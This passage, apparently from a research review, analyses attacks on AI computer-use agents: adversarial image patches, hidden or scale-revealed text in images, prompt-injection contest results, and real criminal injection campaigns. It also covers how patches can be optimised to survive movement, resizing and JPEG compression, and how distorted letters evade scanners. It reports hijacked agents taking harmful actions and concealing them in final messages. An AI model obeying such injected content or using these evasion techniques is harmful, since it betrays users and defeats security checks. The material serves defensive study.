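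In the computer-use scenarios, 3.13% of attempts succeeded, compared with 4.82% for agents that call software tools and 2.51% for coding agents. The computer-use rate was 16.2% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest overall rate in the contest, and 1.1% against Claude Opus 4.5, which had the lowest. Claude's rate for computer use was almost twice its rate with tools. These scenarios excluded three of the 13 models because they could not process images.

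These percentages are much lower than the success rates of 75% and more that universal patches achieved on unseen screens with the same parser, but they aren't directly comparable. The contest figures include every draft that a contestant tried, saw fail and revised. The patch figures include only trials with the finished image, after thousands of optimisation steps. Results for finished texts give a fairer comparison. When the organisers reran successful attacks on the models where they had already worked, at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models.

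The contest's success rates are also lower because an attack counted only if the agent's final message concealed it. Across all settings, Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also passed the grading of the final message, for an overall rate of 8.5%. For Claude Opus 4.5, 23.7% of harmful actions passed and the overall rate was 0.5%, which implies it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. The patch studies did not require concealment.

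Other features of the contest made the attacks easier. Participants could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. The organisers also asked providers to switch off the filters that some of them normally run alongside their models. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

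### Moving an attack from one model to another

A written attack can also work on models its author never tried. The organisers selected 2,679 successful attacks, at most nine for each model in each scenario, and ran them on the contest's models and two others. The results mix all three settings, so they aren't specific to computer use.

How well an attack transferred to other models depended on which model it had first worked on. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model, succeeded 0% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5 and 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Participants could adapt a text that had worked on one model and try it on another, which may have made transfer look easier than it is.

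An attacker who uses text has a large advantage over one who uses image patches. They can pay for access to the most resistant commercial model, keep trying until something works, and then use the same text against weaker models. A patch maker cannot start with that model, because making a patch requires the model's weights, which are private.

The contest also produced a written counterpart to the universal patch, a group of 63 almost identical texts that presented the task as a simulation with its own control panel. With small changes, these texts worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues trace all of them to a single participant.

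### Text hidden in pictures

Several reports of malicious images do not involve optimised patches. Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) describes an attack on coding agents. Researchers put written instructions in an image file in a software project and referred to the image in a file meant for such agents. An agent then followed the instructions during a later task.

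The security company DeepKeep's InkJect technique uses near-invisible writing in images, such as white letters on a white background. According to IT-Online, it worked on GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5, though success rates varied. In one test, a developer asked for a simple information page, and the model also added a login system that gave the attacker administrator access. DeepKeep found that slanting or distorting the letters could defeat scanners that look for text in images, while the model could still read them.

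A related trick hides text that becomes visible only when software shrinks the picture. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes an image that looked harmless at full size but made Google's command-line agent send a user's calendar data to an attacker. The agent was set to approve every tool call automatically.

All these attacks, unlike those with an optimised patch, rely on the model following written instructions. This matters to the dispute because hidden writing works on closed models without any access to their weights, and the picture containing it may look ordinary to a person. It therefore offers much of the secrecy of a patch with far less effort. Unlike a patch, however, it contains letters that a better scanner might find.

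### What criminals have used so far

Real attackers have started with text. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that in July 2026 the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. A month later, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for this kind of attack. In October, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) described phishing emails, found by another security company, Barracuda, that were designed to deceive both the human reader and the reader's AI assistant.

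As of early December 2026, there seem to be no news reports of confirmed use of an optimised patch outside research. This is consistent with attackers preferring easier routes, but it is weak evidence, because patches would also be harder to discover than injected text. A security company can search millions of pages for phrases similar to those used in known text injections. After a patch attack, an investigator might find only an unexplained command and a screenshot containing an ordinary-looking picture, and would have to suspect the picture to find the cause.

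### What a patch still offers an attacker

The main reply to the fourth claim is that a patch gives people and text filters nothing to read. That could become more useful to attackers as developers get better at stopping readable attacks, because some attackers will look for alternatives. In Cao and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified the text as an attack and refused to act on it in about two-thirds of the cases on Booking.com and BBC News. Google's models also seem to have improved. Of the successful attacks that Dziemian and colleagues selected, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. The selection included 344 attacks that had already beaten Gemini 2.5 Pro, which may have raised its figure, but even if all of those worked again, about 37% of the rest must have worked on it too.

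The attacker's need for the model's weights may also exclude fewer victims than it seems. Zhang and colleagues, who criticised the fixed positions in earlier tests, defend the assumption that the attacker has the weights. They argue that many popular agents are open-source and run on open-weight models, and that compromising one popular model could affect many users. This is a fair point about open agents, but it doesn't show that attackers can reach closed ones.

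The agents most exposed to patches are those that use open-weight models, which were also generally among the easier ones to hijack with text. Of the selected attacks, 53% succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B, the highest rate for any model, compared with 2.5% against Claude Opus 4.5. An attacker could therefore often use a plain sentence instead of a patch. The reason to use a patch against these agents is to hide the attack, which matters if the user is watching the screen or if a website removes suspicious text.

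The remaining part of the reply concerns reach. Aichberger and colleagues stress that one image can appear on many screens, but so can a written advertisement or a mass email, and Cao and colleagues describe visible injections as scalable for the same reason. A patch has an advantage when people spread it themselves, because someone may repost an attractive photograph or use it as wallpaper, while hardly anyone would share a banner telling an AI to upload their files.

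An attacker who wants to hijack a commercial agent today, and doesn't mind leaving readable evidence, therefore has little reason to make a patch. For someone who needs to stay unnoticed, or who is attacking an open-weight agent behind a good text filter, the choice depends on how reliable patches are. On that, the two views part on five questions:

1. Does a patch still work when it appears elsewhere on the screen or among different content?
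2. Does it survive when software resizes or compresses the picture?
3. Does it work on agents built on models the attacker never had?
4. How often does the hijacked output lead to a real action on the computer?
5. Can developers stop patches without making their agents worse at ordinary work?

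## Whether a patch survives changes in layout and window position

The screen an agent captures can differ in four ways from the screens an attacker used to optimise the patch. The content around the patch may be different, for instance when a shop shows a product photo next to other products. The patch may have moved because the site ranks the product lower or the user has dragged the window. A window or an icon may cover part of the patch. The whole page may use a different template, with other columns, menus and fonts, because the site has a new design or somebody has reposted the picture elsewhere.

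Researchers have mostly tested changes in the patch's surroundings and position. Aichberger and colleagues changed only the surroundings and left the patch uncovered and in place. Zhang and colleagues and Han and colleagues varied both. Seip and Hein (2026) also varied both in *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, where they attacked agents that choose products in an online shop. Liu and colleagues kept the patch in a fixed position in their main experiment and moved it in a separate control experiment.

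| Study | New surroundings | Shifted patch | Partly covered patch | New page template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aichberger and colleagues | Small changes | No | No | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Liu and colleagues | No | In a control experiment | No | No |
| Han and colleagues | Yes | Between similar slots on a page | No | No |
| Seip and Hein | Yes | Between places in a grid | No | No |

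Several of these studies used more than one website, but the researchers tested each patch only on the page designs they had optimised it for.

### A patch trained at one position

Liu and colleagues optimised a 700-by-500-pixel patch for one fixed spot on a web page. For the control experiment, they tested it at nine positions in a three-by-three grid centred on the trained spot, with 12 trials at each. A trial was a hit if the model's output contained the target command. The patch scored 11 hits in 12 trials at the trained spot and none in 96 trials at the other eight positions. If those 96 trials were independent, the average success rate at the shifted positions is unlikely to be above about 3%.

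The way vision-language models process images helps explain this sharp drop. A model cuts the screenshot into small squares and turns each one into an image token, the visual counterpart of a word fragment. In Qwen3-VL, the squares are 32 pixels wide. If the patch moves ten pixels to the right, every square inside it contains a different slice of the picture, and the pattern no longer lines up with the squares the attacker adjusted it for. If the patch moves exactly 32 pixels, the squares contain the same slices as before, but the model also uses each token's position in the image, which has changed.

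A patch could come to tolerate changes in layout and window position only if the optimisation included them. Liu and colleagues' loss measured success at a single position, so an adjustment that helped there counted as progress even if it made the patch fail at every other position.

Seip and Hein provide evidence that patches fail at new positions because of how they were trained. One of their comparison attacks forces the model to write a particular text. When they optimised it for one position instead of all five in their shop, its success rate fell by about 80%, roughly as expected if a patch works in only one of five places. When trained on all five, the same kind of attack made agents choose the attacker's product 61% of the time. The control experiment therefore shows a limit of patches trained at one position, and other patches may do better. It also raises a doubt about the universal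 patches in the first study, which had a fixed place on the screen too.

### Training on simulated pages

Zhang and colleagues set out to make a patch that works wherever a website shows it. Their attacker is an ordinary user who uploads a picture. This user can't predict where the picture will appear or what will be next to it, but knows what the site generally looks like, since sites rarely change their design from week to week.

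The Chameleon method first produces many realistic pages. GPT-4o takes the code of a real page and replaces the products, prices and posts with empty placeholders. The researchers check how the result looks and have the model correct it over several rounds. A program then fills the placeholders with random picks from more than 5,000 real items from the site, adds the attacker's picture and takes a screenshot. Another model writes a user request that suits the page, and the researchers add as many as ten randomly chosen earlier actions. The program can produce a new page for every optimisation step, so the patch is not optimised against a fixed background.

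The other part of Chameleon concerns attention. Whenever a vision-language model writes a token, it gives each image token a weight that determines how much that part of the picture contributes. Zhang and colleagues noticed that in failed attacks these weights were spread over other items on the page, whereas in successful ones they were concentrated on the patch. They therefore minimise

L = L_text + λ × (A_out / A_in)

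Here L_text is the usual loss for the target command, A_in is the average attention on image tokens inside the patch, A_out is the average on those outside it, and λ sets the weight of the attention term. That term shrinks as the model attends more to the patch and less to the rest of the image.

The researchers tested Chameleon on simulated versions of Amazon, Taobao, RedNote, Bilibili, NetEase Cloud Music and QQ Music, with 1,200 test pages for each. The target was a command to open a specific web address, and an output counted only if it matched exactly. For comparison, they reimplemented the method of Aichberger and colleagues, using 12 handmade screenshots for each picture, with different surroundings. The table shows the percentage of outputs that matched.

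| Model | Earlier patch method, average | Chameleon, average | Chameleon, lowest and highest site |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-7B-DPO | 5.8 | 26.2 | 8.1 to 41.6 |
| OS-Atlas-Base-7B | 6.8 | 32.6 | 23.7 to 43.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 8.6 | 16.6 | 9.4 to 25.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 11.1 | 50.1 | 32.1 to 76.6 |

The researchers removed each part of Chameleon in turn on two of the models to find out which mattered most. Removing the attention term lowered the average from 32.6% to 28.0% on OS-Atlas and from 50.1% to 42.6% on LLaVA. When they kept the attention term but replaced the simulated pages with only 100 manually collected screenshots, the average fell to 16.7% on OS-Atlas and 34.0% on LLaVA.

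The version without the attention term is essentially the earlier method trained on better pages. On OS-Atlas, changing the pages alone raised the success rate from 6.8% to 28.0%, and the attention term added only 4.6 points. The pattern on LLaVA was similar. Most of the improvement therefore came from training patches in many positions and beside many neighbours, which supports the idea that earlier patches failed on changing pages because of how they were trained.

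However, the low figures for the earlier method do not measure the original patches, because Zhang and colleagues used other models and another target. They also describe an optimisation of 5,000 steps, whereas the universal patches in the first study took at least 20,000. Chameleon's own figures could be too high for real websites, because the test pages had new pictures and requests but came from the same simulator as the training pages and shared their design. The figures could also be too low, because exact matching counts an address with an added "www" as a failure, although it might well open the attacker's site.

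### Recomposing real pages

Han and colleagues tested how movement affects their attack, WebMirage, on real websites. The attack is meant to make an agent click on the attacker's item, such as a guitar in a shop or a tutor on a teaching site.

WebMirage first identifies a set of interchangeable slots, places on the page that serve the same purpose and are nearly the same size, such as the cells of a product grid. At each optimisation step, it puts the attacker's picture in one slot and fills the others with harmless pictures of the same kind, such as faces for tutor listings or rooms for holiday lets. It then rebuilds the agent's list of elements and updates the target to match the new label of the attacker's item. Everything outside the slots stays the same.

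The agents visited the real sites in a browser that replaced one picture with the altered version locally, on the researchers' own machine. The researchers call a rendering "seen" if the picture had the same slot and neighbours as during optimisation, and "unseen" if either differed. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the agent clicked on the attacker's item, averaged over five backbones.

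| Type of site | Seen renderings | Unseen renderings |
|---|---|---|
| Retail | 93.8 | 91.0 |
| Accommodation | 94.4 | 91.0 |
| Tutoring | 91.2 | 87.6 |
| Home services | 74.0 | 67.8 |

The agent would not otherwise have made these clicks, because Han and colleagues kept only tasks in which it chose a different item when shown the unaltered picture.

The effects of neighbouring products and position were also measured separately, using 420 shopping tasks in which exactly four products suited the request. When the picture stayed in the same position, the attack's average success rate was 97.4% with one of the three neighbours replaced and 91.4% with all three replaced. When the neighbours stayed the same, the rate fell from 96.8% with no shift in position to 85.6% after three shifts. When both changed, it was 80.0% after three shifts. Changes in position therefore reduced the success rate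 more than changes in neighbours, but a patch trained for both kept most of its effect.

In the same experiments, Chameleon's success rate on unseen renderings was at most 12.5% for any backbone and type of site. This doesn't refute Zhang and colleagues' results, because Han and colleagues gave Chameleon one fixed target, a click on the label that the attacker's item had on a reference page. Once the items moved, that label could belong to another product, in which case a model that produced the target output exactly would still have clicked on the wrong product. Chameleon's original tests used a web address as the target, which stays correct wherever the picture appears.

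WebMirage tests only some of the ways an image can move on a real screen. The image moves between slots of similar size, while the menus, filters and banners around the grid stay in place. The study also excludes agents that click by coordinates, for which the correct output would be a different pair of numbers at every position.

### Drawing attention instead of forcing a command

Seip and Hein designed their attack, PRAC, with this problem in mind. They give up on a target command and optimise the picture only to attract the model's attention. The quantity they maximise, averaged over all positions in the grid and over different competing products, is

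log( Ψ(t, P) / Ψ(t, V) )

Here Ψ(t, P) is the model's total attention to the patch while writing token t, and Ψ(t, V) is its total attention to the whole screenshot. The tokens come from a text in which the model recommends the attacker's product. The optimisation uses this text only to measure attention, not to make the model more likely to produce it. The average also runs over the model's attention heads, the parallel units that each compute their own set of weights, excluding heads with very little attention on the screenshot.

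Optimising for all positions from the start is difficult, so the researchers begin with one position and then extend to all of them. They keep the competing products the same for a while and replace one at a time. They save several versions of the picture from the later stages and choose the one that works best next to products not used in the optimisation.

The agents shopped on a mock clothing site that showed five products in a row. Seip and Hein altered 40 product photos and tested each one five times at every position, with different competitors and under five sets of instructions for the agent. On average, the four open-weight models chose the attacker's product 83.7% of the time when its photo was altered and 20.7% of the time when it was not, which is close to the 20% expected by chance.

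An average over positions can hide the fact that a picture works only in a favourable position, and some models favour certain positions even without an attack. Qwen3-VL and Kimi-VL almost always took the first product when their instructions asked for an action without any reasoning. The table shows how often, in per cent, the models chose the attacker's product under such instructions. The forced-text attack is the one mentioned above, trained on all five positions.

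| Model | Unaltered photo | PRAC | Forced text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 20.2 | 80.8 | 32.5 |
| GLM-4.6V | 23.0 | 78.1 | 56.6 |
| Kimi-VL | 20.1 | 98.9 | 81.7 |
| EvoCUA | 19.9 | 64.4 | 50.2 |

For Kimi-VL, PRAC must have worked at every position. Each position had the same number of trials, so even if every failure had occurred at one of them, the success rate there would still have been above 93%. For Qwen3-VL, PRAC may have worked less well at some positions. Seip and Hein's analysis of the variation implies that a picture's success rate at a given position typically differed by about 17 percentage points from its average over all five. The researchers excluded trials in which the agent made no clear choice, for example because it kept scrolling. These exclusions hardly affect most of the results, but under some instructions they removed 30% of EvoCUA's trials with altered photos.

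Drawing an agent's attention to a picture is easier than forcing it to write an exact command. In the shop, the agent has to pick one of the five products anyway, and nothing in the user's request rules out the attacker's product. By contrast, an agent looking for a T-shirt would almost never write a command to open an unknown website on its own. The shop attack also succeeds if the agent writes any sentence that names the product or clicks anywhere on it, whereas a forced command has to be right in every token. The goal of drawing attention stays the same wherever the picture appears, while coordinates and labels change.

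This robustness comes with limits on what the attack can achieve. PRAC can win a sale for a dishonest seller, but it cannot instruct the agent to open a terminal and copy a private key. It is good evidence that a small picture can keep its influence as it moves around a page, but it does not show whether a long command can survive the same movement.

The attack was less successful in a second test, on a mock booking site with eight listings in two rows. The models chose the attacker's listing 50.5% of the time on average, compared with 11.2% without the attack. Averages for individual models ranged from 25.5% for GLM-4.6V to 89.4% for Qwen3-VL. The booking site had more positions than the shop, but it also had smaller pictures and showed prices and ratings that could sway the agent, so the lower rate does not isolate the effect of the extra positions.

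### Size, budget and scoring

The success rates in these studies range from 0% to nearly 100%, but the researchers set themselves very different tasks.

| Study | Patch size | Perturbation budget | Target | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aichberger and colleagues | 12% to 14% of the screen | 25/255 | A short program | Exact text |
| Zhang and colleagues | One product photo or cover picture | 32/255 | A command to open a web address | Exact text |
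| Liu and colleagues, position control | 700 by 500 pixels | About 32/255 | A terminal command | Output contains the target text |
| Han and colleagues | One listing photo | 16/255 | A click on the attacker's item | The browser clicks on it |
| Seip and Hein, clothing shop | 6.7% of the page | 8/255 | A choice of the attacker's product | Output names the product or clicks on it |

A patch's size has a large effect on its success rate even when everything else stays the same. Han and colleagues built pages with four pictures of equal size and optimised a separate patch for each of three sizes. The average success rate was 62.8% when the patch filled 2% of the screenshot, 85.3% at 5% and 97.4% at 10%. Small photos probably explain part of WebMirage's weaker results on the home-services site, although requests there also depend more on written details such as a babysitter's experience.

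Raising the budget has a similar effect. On Han and colleagues' shopping tasks, patches with a budget of 8 levels had an average success rate of 73.2%. Doubling the budget to 16 levels raised the average to 93.8%, and doubling it again brought it to 98.9%. In the toy model from the beginning, an attacker's push is proportional to the patch's area times the budget. By that rough measure, a photo in Seip and Hein's shop has only about a fifth of the push of the Bluesky picture in the first study. PRAC still did very well, which suggests that its target is much easier.

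Changes in position seem to weaken an attack a great deal if it needs an exact command, but rather little if it only has to get the agent to pick the attacker's product. Among patches that force an exact text from a fixed place, Liu and colleagues' patch scored 92% at its trained position, and the universal patches in the first study scored at least 75% with the screen parser used to make them. Chameleon, which also needs an exact text but has to cope with new positions, averaged between 17% and 50% despite a large budget. Attacks that only have to steer a choice did well in new positions, with PRAC averaging 84% and WebMirage scoring between 61% and 95% on unseen renderings, depending on the backbone and the type of site. The models and pages differ too much between the studies to say exactly how large the effect is.

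Seip and Hein's result for a competing method, Chameleon, calls for particular caution. Chameleon achieved 31.1% in their shop, not far above the rate for unaltered photos. They think it failed because it changes the position and all the competing products at every step, so the optimisation has no steady direction. But they also cut its budget to a quarter of the original and replaced its simulated pages with a simpler kind of random variation. Zhang and colleagues changed the page at every step and still got much better results than the earlier patch method, so the smaller budget may matter at least as much.

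Moving a patch can defeat it if it was trained for one position, though the first study did not test movement. Movement does not stop patches in general, because an attacker who knows a site's design can train a patch for the positions where it would usually appear. This may be enough for a dishonest seller on a shopping site.

### Wallpapers and movable windows

The method of Aichberger and colleagues assumes that the parser draws no boxes in the patch's region, but the windows and icons in front of a wallpaper change. On a victim's computer, a window that covers part of the patch would hide some of the altered pixels. The parser would also mark the window's buttons and text with new boxes and numbers, right next to the visible part of the patch.

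In the toy model, covering half of the patch halves its push. The loss could be greater in a real model, where the effect of each pixel depends on the others. The experiment with patch sizes gives only limited guidance, because Han and colleagues optimised a new patch for each size. A partly covered patch was optimised to work whole, so it would probably do worse than an uncovered patch of the same visible area. An attacker could prepare for this by placing random windows over the patch during optimisation, much as Chameleon varies the neighbours, but the patch might then be weaker when nothing covers it.

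If the agent captures the whole desktop, dragging the browser window can move a picture on a web page by any number of pixels in any direction. With squares 32 pixels wide, the picture can line up with them in 32 × 32, or 1,024, ways, even before counting where on the screen it appears. PRAC trained and tested on five positions in the shop and eight on the booking site. Maximising the browser window removes most of this variation, as does capturing only the web page. In both cases, scrolling can still stop at almost any height and cut off the top or bottom of the picture.

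A decisive test would compare two patches made from the same picture for the same backbone, with the same size, budget and command. The researchers would optimise one at a fixed position in full view, and the other with random shifts and random windows in front of it.

For the wallpaper, researchers would leave each patch in place and cover 10%, 25%, 50% and 75% of it from different sides, using programs that did not appear during optimisation. For the movable window, they would show the picture in a browser at random pixel positions and scroll heights, first with the rest of the page unchanged, then with the surrounding content replaced, and finally in a page template not used to train either patch. They would use the unaltered picture as a control throughout. About 300 screens for each condition would be enough to make a failure meaningful, since no hits in 300 independent trials would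 put the success rate below about 1%. They would also need to report the rate for each degree of covering and each group of positions, because an average could hide a patch that works only when the desktop is clear.

If the patch trained to work when shifted or partly covered still produced the full command in most conditions, ordinary desktop use would offer little protection, and attackers would mainly need more computing time. If it failed once a window covered a quarter of it, a malicious wallpaper would be dangerous mostly at the start of a task, before the agent has opened anything. If it failed at pixel positions between those used in training, patches that force commands would be a threat mainly in maximised windows and on pages with a predictable grid.

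## Whether a patch survives resizing, compression and other resolutions

Compressing or resizing an image recalculates its pixel values, which can erase the small differences between neighbouring pixels that a patch depends on. Dragging the window that shows the image doesn't change those values.

### From the uploaded file to the model

A picture on a website goes through up to four steps before the model receives it.

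| Step | What can change | What an attacker can find out in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Upload | The platform may compress the picture and store copies in several sizes | The exact result, from a test post |
| Display | The browser or desktop scales the picture to fit the page or screen | Common settings, but not each victim's |
| Screenshot | Nothing, unless the agent saves it in a format that discards detail | The format, for open-source agents |
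| Resizing for the backbone | Software shrinks the whole screenshot | The procedure, for open-source agents |

An attacker can avoid recompression by putting the image on their own website or in a PDF sent by email. If a platform does process the image, the attacker can download the processed copy and test it on their own agent. Seip and Hein point out that an attacker can check an image before using it and pick the best of several attempts.

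Aichberger and colleagues did not upload their images to a platform in their multi-step test, and neither did Han and colleagues in their visits to real websites. Their results therefore don't account for any changes a platform makes to an uploaded picture.

### How much of a large patch the model receives

The wallpaper patch in the first study measured 1000 by 1000 pixels in a 3239 by 2159 screenshot, or 14.3% of the area. Shrinking the screenshot leaves this share unchanged but reduces the number of pixels in the patch. If the resized screenshot is W pixels wide, the patch is 1000 × W / 3239 pixels wide. The table lists the patch width for three illustrative values of W.

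| Width of resized screenshot | Size of patch | Pixels left |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 617 by 617 | 38% |
| 1,500 | 463 by 463 | 21% |
| 1,120 | 346 by 346 | 12% |

When the screenshot is resized to a width of 1,120 pixels, each pixel the model receives represents more than eight captured pixels, and the patch shrinks from three million colour values to about 360,000.

An attacker who plans for resizing has fewer values to adjust, but can still change each by the full amount allowed. If the software averages about eight captured pixels and the attacker has shifted all of them by 25 levels in the same direction, the average also shifts by 25. If the shifts go up and down at random, the average typically moves by only about 9. Aichberger and colleagues included the resizing when they optimised their patches, so the gradient tends to shift pixels in the same direction when they are averaged together.

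Unplanned resizing is more of a problem because a slightly different size groups the captured pixels differently, so opposite pixel shifts can be averaged together and cancel out. The patch also covers a different number of the squares that the model divides its input into.

### What JPEG compression removes

JPEG divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of 64 patterns, from a uniform tone to a fine checkerboard. It divides the strength of each pattern by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. In the standard table for brightness, at a quality setting of 75, the step is 8 for the uniform tone and 50 for the finest pattern. If the finest pattern's strength is below 25, the result rounds to zero and the pattern disappears from the block.

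If an attacker shifts each pixel in a block up or down by 8 levels, with no regular arrangement, each of the 64 patterns has a typical strength of 8. In a smooth part of a photograph, compression at quality 75 erases most of the finer patterns. Even at quality 90, the step for the finest pattern is 20, so strengths below 10 are rounded to zero. JPEG files also commonly store colour at half the resolution of brightness, which removes fine colour changes.

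### Measured losses

Seip and Hein's attack draws an agent's attention to a product photo. They tested how well it withstood several changes to the image. The table shows how often the agent named or clicked on the attacker's product, averaged over their four models. With unaltered photos, the average was about 21%. Blur and noise strengths are standard deviations, in pixels for blur and in colour levels for noise.

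| Change to the image | Largest change to a colour value, in levels | Attacker's product chosen (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 87.2 |
| Darkening by 15 levels | 15 | 84.6 |
| Random noise, strength 2 | 10 | 76.3 |
| Random noise, strength 4 | 20 | 38.9 |
| Blur, strength 0.5 | 76 | 65.0 |
| Blur, strength 1 | 167 | 25.2 |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 89 | 28.0 |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 101 | 22.6 |

JPEG compression at quality 75 removed almost all of the attack's effect. Seip and Hein note that every change that disrupted the attack far exceeded their own budget of 8 levels, but size alone doesn't explain the damage. Darkening the image by 15 levels also exceeded the budget but did very little, since it left the differences between neighbouring pixels almost intact. The milder blur changed some values by 76 levels, probably at sharp edges, yet weakened the attack much less than noise that changed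 no value by more than about 20.

The researchers then included compression in the optimisation, using a smooth approximation of JPEG at quality 75, and tested the new photos with real compression at the same setting. The average rose from 22.6% to 41.3%. This recovered less than a third of the loss on average, though Seip and Hein regard it as a large part. Results ranged from 32.4% for GLM-4.6V to 53.3% for Qwen3-VL. An attacker might do better with a larger budget or a longer optimisation.

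The attack on these photos had little margin because its perturbation budget was small. When Seip and Hein halved the budget to 4 levels on a subset of photos, without retuning the attack, its success rate on Qwen3-VL fell from 98.6% to 60.3% without compression.

Attacks with a larger budget can also fail after compression. Ran and Zhao (2026), in *MissClick*, attacked two open-weight models that find the place to click for a given instruction, OS-Atlas and UGround. These models write coordinates digit by digit, on a scale from 0 to 1000. A wrong hundreds digit moves the click a hundred times as far as an equally wrong units digit, so the researchers gave the hundreds digits more weight. They minimised

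L = −Σ aⱼ log pⱼ / Σ aⱼ

where pⱼ is the probability of the attacker's chosen digit at position j, and aⱼ is 100, 10 or 1 depending on its place. The attack could change every pixel of the screenshot by up to 16 levels, which gives it far more room than a patch has.

Ran and Zhao used screenshots from desktop programs, websites and phones, and kept only tasks the model had solved on the unaltered image. They counted a hit when the parsed coordinates fell inside a randomly chosen element, such as a button, but no software carried out the click. The table gives percentages.

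| Processing | OS-Atlas, hits on chosen element | UGround, hits on chosen element | OS-Atlas, normal accuracy | UGround, normal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9 | 62.7 | 84.2 | 88.3 |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 79.3 | 87.5 |
| Blur, strength 1 | 3.1 | 2.3 | 80.8 | 87.7 |

A second version of the attack only had to make the model miss the correct element. It kept more of its effect, with success rates of 13% to 21% after processing, compared with 73% to 75% before. Some of those misses may be due to the processing itself. On screenshots without the attack, OS-Atlas solved 63 fewer of the 1,272 tasks after JPEG compression, so compression must have made it fail at least 6% of the tasks it had originally solved.

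Ran and Zhao did not prepare either version for compression or blur. Their results show that these attacks are fragile when the attacker has not planned for the processing, but an attacker who has made a test post would know what to expect.

### Compression before and after shrinking

The losses may be smaller for a large patch on a high-resolution screen, depending on when the compression happens. Seip and Hein showed their shop at 960 by 540 pixels, with each product photo only 157 by 220 pixels. At that size, the model would probably have used the fine detail that compression removes.

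In the first study's screenshot, by contrast, shrinking to a width of 1,120 pixels would average away the finest detail anyway, leaving mostly patterns that repeat every six captured pixels or more. If a platform compresses the screenshot at its original size, these are among the coarser patterns in each JPEG block. At quality 75, JPEG rounds their strengths to multiples of a step that is mostly between 5 and 8. A patch with a budget of 25 levels could give the patterns strengths several times as large as these steps, so they should mostly survive.

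This is only an estimate, and it doesn't apply if the platform stores a much smaller copy. It also fails if the agent's software compresses the screenshot after shrinking it, because JPEG compression can then remove fine patterns that the model would otherwise have received. A result reported only as "JPEG, quality 75" is therefore hard to apply to other set-ups unless the experiment also reports the picture's size when it was compressed.

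### Patches shown in a real browser

Liu and colleagues showed agents their patches on web pages in a browser, so the images were displayed, captured in screenshots and resized. They attribute part of the gap between their offline tests and live runs to rendering, cropping, compression and small changes in layout. They did not measure the effect of each cause separately, and the agents also failed for other reasons, such as writing explanations instead of commands.

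Even so, the agent's software recognised the attacker's intended action in 47.0% of cases, so at least that share of patches must have kept enough of their pattern to work. The target text appeared in 84.5% of cases, but this is weaker evidence of survival because Liu and colleagues describe that measure as offline in parts of their study.

The conditions favoured the attacker, because the patches stayed in place and the researchers had optimised them on screenshots of the same pages. The experiment shows that a patch made for that set-up survives being displayed in an ordinary browser. It did not cover a social network's image processing or a victim with different display settings.

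### Misleading a model after a screenshot

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) found that some altered images still mislead models when captured in a screenshot. This is further evidence that an attack can survive the step from file to screen. But misleading a model about a picture is easier than making it write a command.

A patch that makes a model issue a command must produce exact text, while a patch that makes it mistake one person for another can produce any sentence with the wrong name. The second kind may therefore still work after the image loses much of the altered detail. If compression lowered the probability of each correct token to 95%, a model that samples its tokens would write the first study's 33-token program intact about 18% of the time, but a two-token false name about 90% of the time.

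A patch that survives a screenshot is therefore most worrying when the attack works by giving the agent a false belief, such as about who is in a photo or which product is best.

### Text that appears only after shrinking

Resizing can also help an attacker, as in Trail of Bits' image-scaling attacks, which exploit the way software shrinks pictures.

Suppose the software reduces a picture to a quarter of its width and height. Each new pixel replaces 16 old ones, but some methods do not use all 16. The simplest, nearest-neighbour scaling, copies one and ignores the other 15. Basic bilinear scaling mixes four. An attacker can alter only the pixels that the method uses. At full size, the altered pixels are thinly scattered and look like slight graininess, but the small version is made only from them and shows letters.

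The attacker needs to know how the software shrinks pictures and by how much. If the software averages all 16 pixels in a block, one pixel that is 160 levels darker than its neighbours darkens the result by only 10 levels, so letters made from such pixels become faint.

Attacks that hide text until a picture is scaled down suit systems that receive the picture as a file, because nothing else resizes it first. They are harder to use against an agent that takes screenshots, because the browser may already have scaled the picture, and moving it by a single pixel can change which of its pixels the scaling software uses. With nearest-neighbour scaling to a quarter of the width and height, there are 16 possible alignments, and the text may appear in only one of them.

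The same effect matters for optimised patches, because if the resizing ignores a pixel, the gradient for that pixel is zero and the optimisation leaves it unchanged. The finished patch may then be harder to see, but it will depend on one particular way of shrinking the screenshot.

### Other screens

Changing the screen resolution affects a wallpaper differently from a picture on a web page. If a wallpaper fills a screen with the same aspect ratio, the patch takes up the same share of the width at any resolution. The first study's patch would again be 346 pixels wide once the screen image was shrunk to a width of 1,120 pixels, although an extra round of scaling could alter its fine detail.

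A screen with a different aspect ratio moves the patch. The first study's screenshots were about 1.5 times as wide as they were high. On a common 16:9 monitor, a wallpaper scaled to the full width would lose a strip at the top and bottom, so in a screenshot resized to 1,120 pixels wide, the centre of the patch would be about 58 pixels closer to the top edge. The patch would stay the same size, but a shift can be enough to defeat a patch optimised for a single position.

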